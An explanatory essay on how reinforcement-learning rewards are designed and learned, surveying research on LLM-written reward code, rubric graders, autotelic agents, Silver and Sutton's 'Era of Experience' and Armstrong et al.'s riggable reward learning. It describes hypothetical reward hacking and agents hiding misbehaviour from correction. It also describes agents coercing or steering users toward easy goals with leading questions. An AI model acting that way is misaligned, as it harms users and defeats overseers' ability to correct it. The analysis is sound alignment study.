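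An agent that rarely reaches its goal almost always receives a reward of zero. It can instead learn from its own exploration how to make a given state more likely. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots this way, without any rewards or demonstrations. Most research in the field uses neural networks with about two to five layers. Using up to 1,024 layers raised performance on movement and object-handling tasks to between 2 and 50 times its earlier level, and the robots behaved in qualitatively new ways. But the researchers still chose the goals, and the method needs a goal that the agent can recognise from the state, such as a tray's position, which rules out goals like giving good medical advice.

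### Getting a language model to write the reward

A language model can write a reward function as computer code when given a written description of the task and a list of quantities that the simulator can measure. *MLREF* (2026) includes an example prompt that describes the model as "a reward engineer" and requests a function that will help an agent learn the task.

For "run forward without falling over", the model might write:

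```
reward = forward speed
         − 0.5 if the body is touching the ground
```

A robot that runs upright at a speed of 2 earns 2 per step. One that slides on its belly at a speed of 3 earns 3 minus a penalty of 0.5, or 2.5, so the robot will learn to slide. Raising the penalty to 2 cuts the reward for sliding to 1 and makes running the better choice.

Mistakes like this are hard to spot in advance, so most systems train an agent with the reward code and then revise the code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes two examples. Text2Reward improves its code using comments from people, while Eureka gives the language model statistics on each part of the reward after training. The model then has to infer from these statistics which part caused the problem.

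*RF-Agent* (2026) organises these revisions as a tree, so that the model can return to an earlier version and try a different change. It found effective reward functions for various control tasks, even with fairly small language models. Testing the candidates requires training an agent repeatedly, so the search is slow and takes a lot of computation. In any system that keeps the best candidate, somebody also has to supply another success test to identify it.

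### Grading against a rubric

A language model can judge medical advice. It receives a request, an agent's answer and a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and checks whether the answer meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), another language model wrote the rubrics. It turned a reference answer to each medical or scientific question into 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

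*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning the judgments into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric for advice on back pain gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for suggesting gentle exercise and 2 for *not* recommending antibiotics. An answer that explains when to see a doctor but mentions neither exercise nor antibiotics gets (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A blank answer gets 0.2, because it also doesn't recommend antibiotics.

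*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 requests, each with about seven criteria. The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 of 81 before training to 30 afterwards, and the average answer became a third shorter. The judge cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes.

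The reward also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric the same and changed the judge, and the trained agents behaved differently. Two models can interpret "explains the risks clearly" differently, just as two teachers can, and an agent learns to satisfy the one that grades it. *Autorubric* tried to check its result with a second judge but also generated new answers, so it couldn't isolate the judge's influence.

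### Agents that choose what to practise

With a success test for every possible goal, an agent can start choosing among them. Cédric Colas and colleagues survey such agents in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), published in a journal in 2022. They define an autotelic agent as one that generates its own goals and its own learning signals. It works in a loop:

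1. It proposes a goal.
2. It attempts the goal.
3. It judges whether it succeeded.
4. It learns from the result, which can also affect what it proposes next.

A robot that moves blocks to whichever tray its owner names is goal-conditioned but not autotelic, because its owner sets the goals. According to *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022), an agent that chooses its own goals can build its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything it can achieve.

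That is difficult when there are thousands of goals and most are impossible. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this in a text world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick up objects and use them to grow plants and animals. A plant needs water, a herbivore needs a plant and a carnivore needs a herbivore. If the agent has to grow a lion and there is no water, it can't succeed, but it isn't told that the goal is impossible. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

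Like the people in some studies of curiosity, the agent favoured goals on which it was making progress. It couldn't keep testing itself on all 25,000, so it used a language model to predict its chance of success at each one. The model learned from the agent's recent successes and failures. Because it represented similar goals in similar ways, a success with one plant could raise its prediction for others. The agent then estimated its progress on each goal:

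progress = | predicted success now − predicted success earlier |

The bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent also goes back to skills it is losing. Suppose its predicted chance of growing a lion has risen from 0.05 to 0.20, while its chance of growing a plant has fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. Its progress is 0.15 for the lion and 0.05 for the plant, so it picks the lion three times as often. The agent picked all its goals at random at first, and one in five later, because otherwise it might never have tried a goal that looked hopeless.

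After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. Agents that picked goals at random or tracked their progress on each goal separately did not reach this level. An agent that was also given each goal's category learned faster, because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one category that it could ignore.

*MAGELLAN* also partly addresses a problem in Gershman's theory of goal choice, which is how a learner can estimate its chances of success at something it has never tried. For goals outside its training set, the agent's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the agent that tracked goals separately and assumed it would fail at anything new. Similarity helped less with the hardest goals, those involving carnivores, where the average error was 0.30. The language model was also very small, and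 Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world learning.

### What the designers still provide

The Little-Zoo agent decides only what to practise next. Gaven and colleagues wrote the goals, the program that judges success, and the rule that progress makes a goal worth choosing. In *What Should I Do Now?* (Colas, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference symposium, Colas contrasts people, who come up with their own goals, with artificial agents, which usually pursue goals their designers give them.

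Designers could go further and let a language model propose goals that nobody had listed and write a rubric for each. Its training and instructions would still influence what it proposed, but nobody would have approved the goals one by one.

But an agent that controlled everything could reward itself for standing still, as a can-collecting robot could if it rewrote its reward function. In Little-Zoo, the progress rule prevents this only because the agent can't rewrite the rule and a separate program decides what counts as success.

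### The "Era of Experience" proposal

Most people who use an AI system want it to pursue their goals rather than its own. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, propose a way to turn a user's vague aim into a test of success.

They object to training AI on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone knows how it will turn out. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, that means asking people who have eaten the cake whether they liked it, instead of asking a chef to assess the recipe.

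In their sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. If a user says "improve my fitness", the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. If she wants to learn Spanish, it might use her exam results. The agent makes its daily decisions based on these measurements. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network uses her reports to adjust which measurements determine the reward.

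Suppose the network starts by weighting steps and sleep equally, each measured as a share of the user's target. In a week of early-morning walks, she reaches 1.2 for steps but only 0.7 for sleep, for a reward of 0.95. A gentler week, with 0.9 for steps and 0.95 for sleep, gives a reward of 0.925, so the agent keeps waking her early. She complains that she is exhausted, and the network changes the weights to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep. The reward is now 0.85 for the week of early walks and about 0.94 for the gentler week, so the agent lets her sleep.

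This approach is attractive because a few complaints can guide a great deal of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton argue that it would also make AI safer, because people could correct a bad reward function before it did much damage, just as they change a target at work when they see someone gaming it. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

The proposal is a sketch with no experiments, but Silver is now working on the broader programme. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had founded a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment body, has backed the company to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human data.

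### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but thinks this plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker could increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure her into saying she is satisfied.

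He thinks adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. If the network can combine 100 different signals but a capable agent could game every combination, a better method of choosing among them makes little difference.

Byrnes accepts that correcting an agent after it misbehaves works well today, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent that wants to keep collecting steps from the paint shaker would then have a reason to hide what it was doing. People often behave well when nobody is watching because they care what others feel and think of them. Byrnes believes these concerns come from innate social rewards, which nobody yet knows how to program.

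Silver had partly anticipated the objection. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he suggested that an agent that noticed it was causing distress would change its goal, but said he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers". Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and in a talk he questioned why people feel threatened by AIs when "They don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that the proposal is itself about AIs that don't exist yet. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which Sutton called for people and machines with different goals to cooperate for mutual benefit. That hope leaves open which reward function would make a machine cooperate when cheating would benefit it more.

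Byrnes is almost certain that such agents would be ruthless, but he argues from how the algorithms work, and nobody has built the system he criticises. His most alarming examples also require an agent that can coerce people, which a fitness app can't do. But an app that only talks to its user can still influence what she asks for.

### Steering a person towards an easy goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), analyse agents that learn what their reward function should be while they are trying to maximise it. A learning process, in their sense, takes everything an agent has done and observed, and gives a probability to each possible reward function. It is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it expects to end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only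 on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter:

P(reward function | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The agent's actions affect only the last term, as evidence about which world it is in.

Suppose a woman tells a fitness app to get her into shape. There is a 60% chance that she wants to run ten kilometres and a 40% chance that she wants to walk more. The app can get her to the running goal 20% of the time and the walking goal 90% of the time. It can ask her neutrally which she wants, and she will answer accurately. Or it can say, "Most people start with a daily walk. Shall I set that up?" She will agree if she wants to walk, and there is an 80% chance that she will agree even if she would rather run.

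If her answer sets the goal, the neutral question earns the app an average reward of:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

After the leading question, she chooses walking with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the app can expect:

0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.82

The table compares these rewards with the chance that she achieves what she originally wanted.

| Question | App's expected reward | Chance she achieves what she wanted |
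|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Leading | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The app will ask the leading question, and its records will show a great improvement. If it tries different wordings and learns from the reward, it will gradually come to use the one that produces easy goals, without having to lie to her or understand that it is manipulating her.

An uninfluenceable version of the app would treat her answer as evidence about what she wanted all along. Since most people who want to run also say yes to the leading question, a yes only lowers the probability that she wants to run from 0.60 to 0.55. The expected reward would be 0.38 for the leading question and 0.48 for the neutral one, so this app would ask the neutral one.

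### Stranger consequences

A riggable agent may even choose something that is worse by every standard it is considering. In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on which parent it asks. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. If asking the mother subtracts 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet the child would have been better off by 1 asking the father, whichever career was right.

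They also trained a simple agent on a grid with both parents, some money for a banker to collect and a stethoscope for a doctor. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them. Until it asked them, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the standard its parents would have given it, taking the money earned −0.1, and picking up the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

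A process can also be open to manipulation without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the average reward function stays the same. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

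### Removing the agent's influence

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by doing so. In the fitness example, the app would aim for the goal the woman would have named before it spoke to her.

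This is hard to implement because someone has to define exactly what counts as asking or answering, and the agent has to estimate an answer that nobody gave. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable". Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on such modification, so letting users correct the agent also gives it something to influence.

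Assistance games avoid the problem by assuming that the person already has a settled goal, but the woman with the app may not have one. She may have meant only that she was tired of being out of breath, and a good trainer might rightly persuade her to try running. If she works out what she wants partly through the conversation, the app has no earlier answer to discover, and ignoring what she has learned since would be a mistake. It is hard to write a rule that lets an agent help someone think about her goals but not push her towards the easy ones.

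### What protects people

People choose many of their own goals and often judge the results, so they too could set standards they are sure to meet. Their limited control over their rewards is part of what stops them. Someone who decides that lunch doesn't matter will still get hungry. Other people also judge the results. A student may stop thinking her Spanish is excellent when a waiter in Madrid answers her in English.

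People also tend to protect what they care about now, for example by refusing an addictive drug. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that some go further, such as people with alcohol problems who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. They change a future reward to support their present goal, whereas the fitness app changes the goal to make the reward easier to get.

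Byrnes thinks pride also plays a large part. He proposes that people find it rewarding to imagine how they look to those they admire, and may do so thousands of times a day. Someone who cheats at a private goal would then lose some of that reward even if nobody found out. This is a hypothesis about the brain. Even if it is right, pride would be an imperfect safeguard against cheating, because it is easy to imagine the approval of people we admire, and a group of friends can all come to admire the same low standard.

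Boredom with easy goals helps too, though some students in Molinaro and colleagues' study still made the same few potions again and again. People also lower a target after missing it, or decide they never much wanted what they failed to get. Apps and salesmen can also steer them with leading questions. Even disulfiram protects only people who keep taking it, and someone who wants to start drinking again can stop taking the drug.
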